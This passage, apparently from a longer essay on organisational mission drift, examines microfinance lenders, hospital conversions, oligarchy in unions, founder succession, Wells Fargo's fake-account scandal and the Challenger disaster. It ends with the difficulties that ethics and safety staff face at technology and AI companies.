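Organisations with social missions held a clear majority of Compartamos while it charged these rates, so profit-seeking outsiders had not taken it over. Those organisations gained from the rates, and the company's managers owned nearly a quarter of it. High interest was already part of the usual microfinance model, because small loans are expensive to make and profits can pay for reaching more people, but Compartamos changed who could keep the profits.

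It is hard to say whether this was drift. The founders wanted to lend to many more poor people, and they did. But once the company could raise commercial money, it had less need to fund its growth with money from existing borrowers. Ashta and Hudon (2009), in *To whom should we be fair?*, argue that fairness to one group of stakeholders often disadvantages another. At Compartamos, existing borrowers paid for an expansion that helped later borrowers, but some of what they paid went to shareholders. The shareholders' gain is hard to justify by the company's original purpose.

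### Do microlenders in general drift?

One famous case may be unusual. Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, in *Financial Performance and Outreach*, examined 124 lenders in 49 countries, using data from 1999 to 2002. They took small loans and a high share of female borrowers as signs that a lender was reaching the poor. Averages for the three main kinds of lender showed a stark trade-off:

| Kind of lender | Average loan | Borrowers who are women | Return on assets | Share of funding from subsidy |
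|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village banks (large groups) | $149 | 88% | −8% | Over a third |
| Small groups that share liability | $431 | 75% | −5% | 28% |
| Loans to individuals | $1,220 | 46% | 1% | 11% |

The lenders that reached the poorest people lost money and relied on subsidies. This does not show that seeking profit makes a particular lender leave the poor, and Cull and colleagues did not find that effect within any kind of lender. Among lenders to individuals, the more self-sufficient ones made smaller loans and lent more to women. However, larger lenders of all kinds tended to make bigger loans, as did older lenders to individuals. The economists say that this is not mission drift in the strict sense. They had only one observation per lender, so they could compare old lenders with young ones but could not track changes in any of them.

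Mersland and Strøm's *Microfinance mission drift?* (2010) followed 379 lenders in 74 countries between 1998 and 2008, usually for four years each. The average loan, adjusted for local prices, did not rise over the period, while average income per person in developing countries nearly doubled. The study also found no general move towards individual loans or city customers. It counted any increase in average loan size as drift, even when the increase came from existing clients doing well, so it would have been more likely than Cull and colleagues' study to find drift.

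But the pull of profit was there in their data. Their model of a lender, if one leaves out deposits and risk, comes down to a short formula:

average loan = (profit per client + operating cost per client) ÷ margin on each dollar lent

Suppose a lender earns a margin of 20 cents per dollar lent, spends $30 a year on each client and wants a profit of $10 per client. Its average loan has to be $200. If new investors want $30 per client, the average loan has to rise to $300, which probably means finding richer clients. If the lender also cuts its costs from $30 to $10 per client, the average loan can return to $200. Mersland and Strøm's statistics fit this account. Loans grew with profit per client and even more with cost per client, and they think falling costs hid the effect of the search for profit.

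The two studies therefore differ less than their reputations suggest. Both found that lenders can earn money and still serve poor people, but that they face pressures towards larger loans. The data on drift over time support Mersland and Strøm, but they sampled only lenders that had paid for a rating, mostly to attract outside funding, and these may not represent other lenders.

Loan size is also a crude measure of drift. CGAP's *What's the Impact of Loan Size in Microfinance?* points out that a client's first loans are small mainly because the lender is cautious, so it is a mistake to read a rising average as drift. Loan size can also miss real drift, which matters more for Compartamos. In the formula, a lender can satisfy its investors by raising its margin while keeping its loans just as small, so a researcher looking only at loan size would find nothing wrong even if the lender charged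 poor people 100% interest.

Competition might also make it harder for a lender to serve its weakest customers. Mersland and Strøm cite McIntosh and Wydick, who argued in 2005 that rivals limit a lender's ability to subsidise these customers with profits from its better ones. Their argument assumed a fixed number of customers, whereas the number in Mersland and Strøm's sample was growing by 44% a year. The pressure may be stronger in a market that has stopped growing.

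### Hospitals that became for-profit

Hospitals allow a more direct test, because hundreds of American nonprofit hospitals have become for-profit without moving. The main difficulty is that hospitals often convert as a last resort after years of financial trouble, so poor care after a conversion may have begun long before it.

In *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002) tracked the care of elderly patients from 1984 to 1995 in nonprofit and government hospitals, before and after the hospitals became for-profit. One to two years after a conversion, a patient's chance of dying within a year of admission was about 9 percentage points higher than it had been at least five years before the conversion. The estimate is imprecise (the data are consistent with an increase of 2 to 17 points), and in the main analysis the increase had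 disappeared by the third year. Hospitals cut staff and wages around the time of conversion. Deaths did not rise when for-profit hospitals became nonprofit or government-run.

The economists had expected a profit-seeking hospital to cut costs where outsiders would struggle to notice. The main analysis found no clear increase in deaths within 30 days, which people can more easily blame on the hospital. *Hospital Ownership Conversions* (Sloan, 2002) similarly found no effect on deaths in hospital but more complications from pneumonia. The promise-keeping condition would predict this pattern, since the expected penalty for a breach is small when nobody can see it.

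Later hospital conversions to for-profit status look better. Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha compared 237 hospitals that converted between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar ones. The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* quotes their conclusions that finances improved and that quality, mortality and the proportion of poor patients did not differ. Jha told the Harvard Gazette in 2014 that the question of for-profit status is "a distraction" for people who want better hospital care.

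Herpfer, Lin and Maturana (2024) reached a less comforting conclusion in *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders*, which studied 5,064 hospitals, 509 of which converted between 1991 and 2019. Conversion led hospitals to spend less on emergency rooms, treat fewer patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and perform more profitable surgery. Patients were less satisfied, and the new owners replaced doctors on the boards with people who had business degrees. The study made use of laws in some states that made conversion harder, for example by requiring the attorney general's approval. If those laws affect hospitals only by discouraging conversion, they can help to separate its effects from those of earlier financial trouble.

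The evidence on deaths is mixed, and the two later studies seem to disagree about poor patients. Herpfer and colleagues have the stronger design for studying the choice of services, because they address why hospitals convert. They also found that nearby nonprofit hospitals received more emergency patients after a conversion, so these hospitals took on some of the work that the converted hospital gave up, at their own expense.

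Nonprofit status gives only partial protection, however. Herpfer and colleagues conclude that competition forces nonprofit hospitals to pursue profitable work too. They think the tax code is a major reason nonprofits still provide so much unprofitable care, because the services that hospitals cut after converting had been required for their federal tax exemption. Resource dependence supports the charter here, because the government grants a valuable exemption in return for charitable care. The exemption is also worth more as a hospital's profits rise, so the penalty for giving up the mission grows with the temptation to pursue profit.

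## What do growth and changes of leadership do to founding values?

A young organisation usually consists of a few dozen people who joined because of its purpose. If it succeeds, it soon has hundreds of employees who never worked with the founders, and eventually the founders leave. Either change can make the organisation drift from its charter, even if it has plenty of money and no rivals.

### The iron law of oligarchy

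Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist, studied the socialist parties and trade unions of the early twentieth century, whose commitment to equality should have made them unusually good at resisting rule by a few. His book *Political Parties* (1911) concludes that they failed, and that every organisation will. In *Oligarchy*, an extract from the book, Michels explains that the trouble starts when members appoint delegates, which they do because ten thousand people can't meet regularly or settle every dispute together.

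At first, members keep tight control over their leaders. In the early Italian farm workers' leagues, a chief needed four-fifths of the votes, and a representative could not negotiate wages without a written authority signed by every member. Some English unions chose delegates by lot or took turns. These methods work only while any member can do the job. Once the work involves law, budgets and public speaking, members want delegates who are good at it, and the delegates improve with practice that other members don't get. The German socialists opened a school for officials in Berlin in 1906. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 101 already worked for the movement or got a job in it straight after the course, and the other 40 went back to manual labour.

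Skilled delegates know they are hard to replace. In 1864, a member of the General Association of German Workers proposed a change to its rules. Its president, Ferdinand Lassalle, threatened to resign, and the association expelled the member. In May 1906, 24 of Italy's 27 socialist deputies gave up their seats in a dispute with party members over the general strike. Voters re-elected 21 of them.

By this stage the leaders depend on the organisation for their income and status, so they have good reason to avoid anything that might destroy it. Michels, who argued that organisation leads to oligarchy, found that even radical socialists accepted the loss of internal democracy, because they thought the organisation was the only means to socialism and so had to come first. This is goal displacement, in which an organisation's survival replaces the purpose it was meant to serve.

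The law is about who rules, however, and a small ruling group doesn't always abandon the purpose. Michels noted that the revolutionary wing of the German party wanted a powerful central executive because it feared that new members would be less committed to the cause as the party grew. Oligarchy makes drift easier because members lose the power to stop it, but it also lets committed leaders resist members who want something easier.

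The tendency towards oligarchy seems to be common. *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (Shaw and Hill, 2014) tested it on 683 wikis, websites that volunteers write together. The data supported Michels, although many people had hoped that such projects would be more democratic than older organisations.

### A union that stayed democratic

The best-known exception is the International Typographical Union, which represented printers in North America. Two political parties competed for office in the union, and members regularly had a real choice between them. Lipset (1988) recalls that he first wrote about the union as a student in 1943, because it "demonstrated that the 'iron law' was not made of iron." He, Martin Trow and James Coleman later surveyed 434 of its New York members, as well as shop chairmen and the leaders of both parties, for the book *Union Democracy* (1956).

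*Union Democracy* accepts Michels's view that organisations tend towards oligarchy, and examines what held it back in a printers' union. The union had grown out of local unions that valued their independence. Its members had similar backgrounds, and they belonged to many printers' associations, where they could learn political skills outside the leaders' control. Each of the union's two parties also had a reason to expose the other's misconduct. According to AcaWiki's summary of the book, no single condition explained the result, and the researchers mostly compared two factors at a time, so they could not estimate how much each one mattered. It is also unclear how far the findings apply beyond printers.

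Still, the two-party system fits Michels's observation that leaders usually give way only to rival leaders, and rarely to ordinary members. The printers had a permanent opposition with enough skill and information to challenge whoever was in office. Almost no companies or charities have anything similar, so their members and staff have to organise an opposition from nothing each time they think the leaders have strayed.

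### Letting outsiders in, and outliving the goal

A growing organisation also encounters people who were there before it. Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) examined the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the US government set up in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor region. Because local opposition could have crippled it, the Authority handed much of its agricultural programme to the region's state agricultural colleges, whose advisers had close ties to the Farm Bureau, an organisation of mostly better-off farmers.

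Selznick called this co-optation, in which an organisation protects itself by giving potential opponents a share in making its policy. Sharing control changed the Authority's policy. Its agricultural staff sided with their new partners against other federal agencies, including one that helped poor farmers, and the Authority gave up its early policy of keeping wide strips of land around its reservoirs in public ownership. The arrangement probably helped to protect the electricity programme, so it was not simply a failure. But the Authority described it as grassroots democracy, even though the farmers with the least power had little say.

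An organisation's efforts to survive can also do some good. In 1957 David Sills published *The Volunteers*, a study of the polio charity now called the March of Dimes. Michels would have expected the charity's officials to cling to their posts, but Sills found that its volunteers valued it for more than its work on polio, and he thought it well placed to take up a new goal. The next year it took up birth defects. A national network of experienced fundraisers is expensive to build, and disbanding it would have been wasteful if it could help fight another disease.

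Self-preservation looks much the same to insiders at the polio charity and at the Tennessee Valley Authority. But the charity had largely finished its original job, while the valley still had plenty of poor farmers for the Authority to help.

### How quickly newcomers outnumber the founders

Growth would dilute founding values even if nobody sought power and no outsider had to be appeased. Suppose an organisation starts with 50 people, doubles its headcount every year and loses 15% of its remaining founding staff each year. The founding staff's share of the total after *t* years is (0.85 ÷ 2)^*t*:

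| Year | Total staff | Founding staff left | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 1 | 100 | 43 | 43% |
| 2 | 200 | 36 | 18% |
| 3 | 400 | 31 | 8% |
| 4 | 800 | 26 | 3.3% |
| 5 | 1,600 | 22 | 1.4% |

The 15% yearly departure rate is realistic. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) found that yearly staff turnover averaged about 13% in a sample of young technology companies. But growth reduces the founding staff's share more than departures do. Even if all 50 founding staff stayed, they would be only 3.1% of the total after five years. Slower growth would help much more than preventing departures. At 20% growth a year, with the same departure rate, the founding staff would still be about 18% of the total.

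If everyone else also leaves at a rate of 15% a year, the company has to hire 920 people in the fifth year. More than half of its staff are then in their first year, and newcomers outnumber the remaining founding employees by about 42 to one. The company's values will depend almost entirely on whom it hires and what they learn when they arrive.

Suppose the organisation wants 80% of its staff to be committed, meaning that they would defend its purpose even when that requires sacrifice. All the founding staff are committed, but only 20% of qualified applicants are. The founding staff are now so few that about 80% of newcomers must be committed too. If interviewers accept 90% of the committed applicants, they can accept only about 6% of the others. It is hard for interviewers to be that accurate, especially when every applicant has read the mission statement and knows what to say.

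Training could make up for weaker selection. If the interviewers let in 30% of the uncommitted applicants, 43% of the recruits would be committed when they arrived, and training would have to win over 65% of the rest. If each year's recruits learn mainly from those hired the year before, and pick up 90% of their teachers' commitment, by the fifth year commitment will have fallen to 59% of what the founders had. It would stay at 90% if every group learned directly from the founders, but 22 people can't train 920 and also do their jobs. A clear written charter would reduce these losses, although newcomers may still read it differently from the people who wrote it.

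These numbers are illustrative, and headcount does not measure power. The 22 founding employees may well hold most of the senior posts, in which case the oligarchy that Michels deplored protects the founding purpose from dilution. An organisation that hires for agreement with its leaders may get people who believe in the charter or people who will go along with whatever the leaders decide. The two groups are hard to tell apart until the leaders change their minds about the charter.

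### What comes after the founder

The sociologist Max Weber described this dependence on a few people in *Economy and Society*, published after he died in 1920. He called authority charismatic when people obey a leader because they believe the leader has exceptional gifts. Such authority is unstable because it depends on one person and leaves little room for rules or budgets. When the leader goes, the followers need a successor, and those who work for the movement still need to make a living from it. They may look for someone with similar gifts, accept the leader's own choice, or turn to the leader's family. Over time they attach the authority to an office or a set of customs, so that people obey whoever holds the post.

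Weber called the shift from a founder's personal authority to rules and offices the routinisation of charisma. This shift lets a purpose outlive its founder, but it also changes the purpose, because the people who write the rules have careers to protect and can only include what they manage to put into words.

The best data on this transition come from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which studied young technology companies in Silicon Valley from the mid-1990s. Its researchers asked founders whether they had an organisational model in mind when they started, and asked the current chief executives the same question about the present. They sorted the answers by what was supposed to keep employees at the company, how it chose them and how it controlled their work. Five combinations were common. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*,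 counted how many survived until the researchers' visit:

| Model | Why people stay | Hired for | Controlled by | Founders with this model | Still in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills | Colleagues | 49 | 25 |
| Star | Interesting work | Potential | Professional norms | 13 | 6 |
| Commitment | Belonging | Cultural fit | Colleagues | 11 | 7 |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills | Formal rules | 8 | 5 |
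| Autocracy | Money | Skills | The boss | 5 | 3 |

Another 70 founders had mixtures that fitted none of the five. The companies were mostly about six years old, and only around half of those founded on one of the five models still had it. Of the 40 that had left one, 23 had moved to a mixture and 13 to a bureaucracy. Bureaucracy was also the only model that had become much more common overall, as Weber would have predicted. Eight founders had planned one, but 26 chief executives were running one. None of those 26 ran a company founded on the commitment model. This hints that hiring for cultural fit helps a model to last, though 11 companies are too few to be sure.

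### What it costs to change a founder's model

Companies that changed their model tended to have higher employee turnover. Baron, Hannan and Burton had turnover data for 101 companies from 1991 to 1995. Their simplest regression predicts that yearly turnover was about 14 percentage points higher at a company that had changed all three parts of its model than at one that had changed none. (They report 3.9 points, but the regression predicts the square root of turnover, and they squared the difference between two roots instead of subtracting the squares.) Companies with higher turnover also tended to have slower revenue growth.

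The people who left seem to have been mainly the old guard. For each part of the model that had changed, the share of staff with at least five years' service was about 4.6 points lower, after accounting for the company's age, size and recent turnover. This matters for drift, because long-serving employees are the ones who remember the original promise. If they leave after one change, fewer people will notice the next. (Some leave in protest, which can itself put pressure on managers.)

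Baron and colleagues could not tell exactly when each company had changed its model, so high turnover might have prompted some of the changes. The 2006 study therefore followed the companies from the interviews until June 2001. Of 154 companies, 28 failed, and those that had changed their founder's model failed at about three times the rate of the others. Hiring an outsider as chief executive made no appreciable difference on its own. Among the 42 companies that went public, market value grew about 5% more slowly each month at those that had changed their model, provided no outsider had become chief executive. Hannan and colleagues calculate that after three years a company that kept its model would be worth 5.8 times as much as an otherwise identical one that changed. That figure probably overstates the effect, because it is so large and comes from so few companies.

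A hidden problem could still have caused both the change and the failure. The researchers looked for one and found nothing beyond industry, revenue and age, which they had already controlled for. The larger limitation here is that an employment model is not an ethical commitment. Replacing "we hire for potential" with "we hire for skills" may upset people, but it breaks no promise to the public. The findings do suggest that employees treat the founder's way of running a company as part of the deal they accepted, and many would probably feel the same about a stated purpose they had joined to serve. If so, a company that broke its promise would lose employees, and leaders who want to keep the promise can use this as an argument.

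### Are founders better guardians than their successors?

Among the Stanford companies, 57% of those with a founder still as chief executive had kept the original model unchanged, compared with 23% of those run by someone else. Of the founder-led companies, 12% had made large changes, to two or three parts of the model, compared with 40% of the others.

These figures are weaker evidence for keeping founders than they look, because boards don't replace founders at random. Boards often replace a founder because they want the company to change, and companies that outgrow their founders may also outgrow their founders' methods. The figures also mean that 43% of founders who stayed in charge had changed something themselves.

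Changing a company's model may do more harm when the founder makes the change. Among companies that changed their model, market value grew more slowly if no outsider had taken over than if one had, and turnover showed a similar but weaker pattern. Hannan and colleagues suggest that employees see a bigger breach of trust when the person who made the deal also breaks it. But failure rates were nearly the same in both cases, so the evidence for greater harm is thin.

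The effect of losing a founder is easier to isolate when the founder dies than when the founder is replaced, because nobody chooses the timing of a death to suit the company. *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change* (2024) used premature deaths for this reason, with administrative data on American start-ups. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *what happens to a business when the founder leaves*, the companies became about 50% less likely to change after losing a founder, especially in a recession or a time of uncertainty. Danny Kim, one of the researchers, thinks this is because founders are important in leading change.

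This seems to contradict the Stanford results, probably because the two studies describe different events. A new chief executive with a mandate from the board can remake a company, while colleagues who have just lost a founder unexpectedly may struggle to change anything. The deaths also suggest that founders are often best able to change an organisation. They can adapt a charter honestly or abandon it. At Compartamos, the founding organisation was still the largest shareholder when the company charged its very high interest rates, and at Queen of Angels the claim for past services came from the religious order that founded the hospital.

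Losing a founder can still weaken a company's purpose in ways that appear later. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, also used premature deaths and found that a founder's departure raised staff turnover. The effect was stronger in older and larger start-ups, and among employees who had worked with the founder the longest. A company that loses its founder is therefore likely to lose some of the other people who remember its original purpose, when growth has already made them a small share of the staff.

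How much the founder matters may also depend on how strongly the organisation was built around a cause. Haveman and Khaire (2004), in *Survival beyond succession?*, studied magazines founded in the United States between 1741 and 1861, many of which existed to promote a religious or political belief. They expected a founder's departure to be more dangerous for these magazines, because an equally zealous successor is hard to find, and they found that ideology strongly affected the link between losing a founder and closing down. Closure doesn't measure drift, though, since a magazine could close without abandoning its cause or survive by dropping it.

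None of these studies measured whether founders or successors were better at keeping a published ethical promise, so any answer is an inference. Founders seem less likely to change the original design, and when they leave, other committed people tend to follow. But keeping a founder in charge, for example through permanent voting control, protects whatever the founder wants now, which may not be what the charter promised ten years ago. It also only postpones the succession. Haveman and Khaire suggest that ties to a like-minded organisation can help prepare for it. A magazine tied to a church, for example, could ask the church to help find an editor who shared the cause.

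## How do written rules and daily work come apart inside an organisation?

A founder who leaves good written rules still depends on other people to apply them every day. Those people also have to meet targets and please their managers, and the rules rarely specify what takes priority when these demands conflict. Daily work can therefore depart from the rules even in an organisation that has plenty of money and is still run by its founder.

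### Policies adopted to look legitimate

One explanation is that many organisations never closely connected the rules to the work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations adopt many of their policies, departments and procedures because society expects a proper organisation to have them. Having them makes a school or company look legitimate, which brings it money and protects it from accusations of negligence, whether or not they improve its work.

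General rules often fit particular jobs badly. A curriculum that the government requires may not suit the pupils in the room, and rules from different authorities may conflict. Close inspection would put these inconsistencies on record, so managers inspect lightly, keep the goals vague, leave the work to professionals and let colleagues sort out problems informally. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals count the patients they treat and try to ignore how many they cure. This is decoupling, and it doesn't require anyone to lie, because everyone finds it easier to assume that everyone else is acting in good faith.

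Meyer and Rowan illustrate their theory but don't test it. They expect decoupling mainly where outsiders struggle to judge the results. An ethics policy is a likely candidate because customers can't inspect a company's ethics as easily as they can inspect a car.

Since 1977, outsiders have put more pressure on organisations to do what their policies require. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that this pressure has made means–ends decoupling more common, where people carry out a policy but it does not serve its purpose. They think it is now more widespread and consequential than policy–practice decoupling, where people do not carry out the policy. One reason is that organisations end up diverting resources from their main goals to monitoring and constant reform. Means–ends decoupling is also harder to catch, since an inspector who checks only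 whether staff follow the policy will find nothing wrong.

### Wells Fargo's values and its sales goals

In its 2012 Vision and Values statement, the American bank Wells Fargo told the public that it started with "what the customer needs" rather than what the bank wanted to sell. In February 2020, the US Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Criminal and Civil Investigations* quoted that statement alongside conduct the bank had admitted. Between 2002 and 2016, employees forged customers' signatures, opened accounts without their consent, and altered their contact details so that the customers would not find out.

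Wells Fargo's independent directors had already hired a law firm to investigate. Its lawyers conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents for the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). The report traces the misconduct to the sales goals of the retail division, called the Community Bank, which earned more than half of the company's revenue. The division's strategy was to sell more products to existing customers, and its leaders usually raised the goals every year, often knowing they were out of reach. Managers called the goals "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the regions to meet them.

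Daily reports ranked managers by sales, and some managers called their branches several times a day to ask for the latest numbers. Daily targets went up every January, and some areas allowed no paid time off or training that month. Staff turnover was at least 30% a year between 2011 and 2015, so many of the branch employees were inexperienced, and the top sellers often became managers.

Bonuses also depended on sales, but they were small. In early 2012 a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn an extra $250 for the quarter. Eleven a day could earn $500, and 13 could earn $800. Over roughly 65 working days, that is between $4 and $12 a day, which seems a small reward for forging a signature. The lawyers reviewed 1,341 records of employees who had lost their jobs or resigned over sales misconduct. These employees seldom mentioned bonuses and mostly blamed pressure from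 managers. They had an obvious reason to blame their managers, but other evidence supported their account.

Bankers who missed their goals risked shaming, a poor review and sometimes dismissal. The bank also fired people for cheating, so an employee with an impossible target could lose the job either way. But everyone could see a missed target the next morning, while the bank might never discover a false account. A values statement alone could do little to counter that incentive to cheat, which fits the earlier finding that a code makes no detectable difference unless someone enforces it.

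Consultants identified 1,534,280 Wells Fargo deposit accounts, opened between May 2011 and July 2015, that customers may not have authorised. They flagged these accounts from suspicious patterns in the data, so some may have been genuine. The Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report* puts the total at up to 2.1 million accounts. The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees over sales violations, and its directors learned that number only from the settlements of September 2016, which cost the bank $185 million. Meanwhile, the bank was promoting the results of its sales strategy to investors. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the figures it published between 2012 and 2016 included accounts that were unused, unneeded or unauthorised.

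### When following the rule defeats its purpose

So far this is policy–practice decoupling, because a published value had no effect on the sales system. But the Community Bank also had a rule to protect customers, which its employees followed in a way that made it useless.

The division tracked how many new accounts received more than a trivial deposit, because an empty account often meant that the customer had not wanted it. From 2010, district managers risked losing some of their bonus if fewer than 85% of new accounts received such a deposit. At one point, bankers got credit for a new account only if it held $100. Some employees responded by moving a customer's money from an existing account into the new one, or by briefly depositing their own money, so a deposit no longer showed whether the customer wanted the account.

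The minimum also became a target. The head of the Arizona region told a district manager to stay above a required rate of 87.5%, and warned of the "opportunity costs" of having customers put money into every account. Customer surveys could also be manipulated. One branch manager falsified customers' telephone numbers, and told her staff to do the same, so that the bank could not reach people who might give a poor score. The bank eventually deleted at least 192 numbers.

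The deposit rate fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, as the goals became harder to reach. The growth in goals slowed from 2013, and by 2016 the rate was above 95%. This is roughly what one would expect if the goals caused the problem. But newspaper reports in 2013 also led the bank to look harder for misconduct, so one can't tell from the timing how much of the rise came from slower growth in goals and how much from more scrutiny.

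Senior executives had plenty of warning. An internal memorandum of 2004 recorded 63 cases of staff manipulating their sales in 2000 and projected 680 for 2004. In November 2013 the chief executive, John Stumpf, asked how many people the bank was firing for sales violations, and was told it was about 1% of the division's employees a year. Stumpf and Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the division, found this reassuring because it seemed to mean that nearly everyone was honest. Wells Fargo's directors point out that the figure included only the employees who got caught. It was also a yearly rate, which over five years amounts to about five dismissals for every hundred jobs.

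### How a moral choice becomes a business one

Stumpf and Tolstedt treated a figure about fraud as a fairly good performance statistic. Tenbrunsel and Messick's *Ethical Fading* (2004) describes how people come to see things this way. Through self-deception, they lose sight of the moral side of a decision and see it as an ordinary business decision. According to the University of Notre Dame, Tenbrunsel defines ethical fading as not realising that a decision has ethical implications and so leaving ethical criteria out of it.

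Tenbrunsel and Messick name four things that make this easier: euphemisms, a slippery slope of small steps, mistakes about causes, and limits in how people see themselves. Wells Fargo has clear examples of at least two. Its staff sold "solutions" and called fraud "gaming". Its executives blamed misconduct on the employees they dismissed and largely overlooked the goals that had pushed those employees into it. The slippery slope is more of a guess. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts and the manager's husband had 21, and opening accounts for relatives who don't mind is an easy first step towards opening them for strangers.

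Punishment can make the fading worse. *Ethical Fading*, an article by the law firm Cooley, cites an experiment on whether people would keep to an agreement. Those who faced a possible fine for breaking it cheated more than those who faced no penalty. The researchers' explanation is that the threat of a fine made people see the choice as a financial calculation rather than an ethical dilemma. This complicates the earlier condition for keeping a promise, because a small penalty may make people value keeping it less.

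People can also use ethical fading as an excuse. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel's *Stumbling Into Bad Behavior* argues that people who focus on goals such as sales quotas often fool themselves unconsciously. But an employee who enters a false telephone number so that a customer can't complain presumably knows what the number is for. The Department of Justice reports that the division's top managers knew about the illegal practices as early as 2002. In 2004, Tolstedt wrote that it was "asking for trouble" to pay bankers for daily sales alone.

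The idea fits the goal-setting better than the fraud. A manager can know that some employees cheat and still see next year's sales target as purely commercial, even though the target makes more cheating likely.

### Challenger and the moving baseline

Wells Fargo's employees broke rules they knew about, whereas people at NASA, the American space agency, mostly followed procedures that allowed more and more danger over time.

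On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. A joint in one of its booster rockets had failed. Two rubber O-rings, a main one and a backup, were supposed to seal each joint. In the original design, hot gas was never meant to reach them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced what happened to that standard:

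| Flight | Damage found afterwards | How NASA responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded a main O-ring by 0.053 inches | Flights continued, and nobody reported the damage at the next top-level flight review |
| February 1984 | Main O-rings on both boosters had eroded | NASA accepted some erosion, on a calculation that it could not exceed 0.090 inches |
| January 1985 | Gas had passed main O-rings, and heat had reached a backup | NASA accepted the contractor's view that this was "not desirable but is acceptable" |
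| April 1985 | A main O-ring had eroded by 0.171 inches without ever sealing, and its backup had eroded too | A manager imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |

The 1984 decision shows how the standard for acceptable damage shifted. Engineers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, calculated the worst possible erosion and showed in a laboratory that an O-ring with slightly more damage (0.095 inches) still held. After that, an eroded O-ring counted as evidence that the engineers had predicted correctly, rather than as a design fault. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a second shuttle, compares NASA's record of past flights to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to hold each larger problem.

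The O-ring damage in April 1985 was nearly twice the supposed maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested that this should have cast doubt on the calculations for the other joints. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, replied that a leak test before the flight had used too little pressure to reveal a faulty seal, and that later tests used more. The explanation was reasonable but incomplete, and the flights continued. Higher pressure in the leak tests also blew holes in the putty that protected the O-rings. The first nine flights had produced one damaged O-ring in the joints between booster segments. After NASA raised the test pressure in those joints, more than half of the flights had damage there.

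The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the ‘Normalization of Deviance’* reports that she began her research expecting to find "amoral, calculating managers" who had broken the rules, but found people who had consistently followed them. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why each decision seemed sensible at the time. A flight with damage was often followed by one without, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. The most alarming damage came after exceptionally cold weather, which nobody expected to return. Damage also came to look normal as it became common.

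Even the engineers who tried to stop the Challenger launch partly relied on the moving baseline. The night before, they advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature on the coldest previous flight. That flight, in January 1985, had returned safely even though heat had reached a backup O-ring. On the morning of the accident, the joints were at about 31°F.

Not everyone had come to see the danger as normal. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in writing that the O-rings could cause a catastrophe and "loss of human life". Sources disagree about what senior people knew. The Presidential Commission concluded that those who decided to launch were unaware of the recent O-ring problems, while Vaughan writes that everyone at NASA knew about them. Both could be nearly right, because senior managers could have known that O-rings were eroding without knowing why it mattered.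 In February 1985, the top-level review received a single reference to the damage, which called it acceptable partly because the joint had a backup, although NASA had officially stopped relying on that backup in 1982.

An ethical commitment can weaken in the same way if managers compare each request for an exception with the last exception they granted. They would notice the weakening sooner if they had to compare each request with the original commitment.

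### People whose job is to object

One obvious remedy is to employ people to notice and stop the slide. NASA had safety staff, but the Presidential Commission found that nobody had thought to invite any of them to the decisive teleconference on the eve of the launch. Vaughan notes that the safety office relied for its money and authority on the organisation it was meant to oversee, and couldn't run its own tests.

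After the accident, the commission recommended a new safety office with independent funding and direct authority over all of NASA's safety staff. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. Each space centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director and was funded by the activities it was checking. This was decoupling too, because NASA had the recommended office but not the independence it was meant to provide. In 2003, after years of accepting damage from falling foam, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and another seven people.

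Wells Fargo had a similar weakness. Its divisions ran many of their own control functions, including risk and human resources. The Community Bank's risk officer worked with Tolstedt to keep the board from learning how many employees had been dismissed.

Technology companies have more recently hired people to put ethical principles into practice. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed some of them for *Owning Ethics* (2019). These "ethics owners" had to work within beliefs already strong in Silicon Valley, for example that talented engineers can be trusted to judge for themselves, that technical fixes can solve most problems, and that the market decides what a company can afford to do. Ethics owners who want to be heard tend to present moral concerns as technical or commercial ones. This may get the concerns dealt with, but it may also encourage the ethical fading that Tenbrunsel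 and Messick describe.

Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin, Andrew Smart and Riitta Katila studied people who were trying to build ethics into AI products. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) describes three obstacles they faced. Companies organised work around product launches, so it was hard to make ethics a priority. Companies also rewarded what they could measure, and a harm that never happened doesn't appear in any metric. Finally, frequent reorganisations cut ethics workers off from the colleagues and knowledge they relied on. Without firm institutional backing, people who raised concerns took a personal risk, which was greater for those from marginalised backgrounds.

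Both are interview studies, so they are better evidence of how ethics work fails than of how often it fails. People in these jobs may also notice the arguments they lost more than the ones they won. But the obstacles closely match those at NASA and Wells Fargo, where the schedule or the sales figures usually took priority over a concern that was hard to quantify. Whether such staff (including OpenAI's safety teams) can hold a company to its principles depends largely on whether they can delay a launch and whether the managers they might delay control their budget.

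### Are these policies only window dressing?

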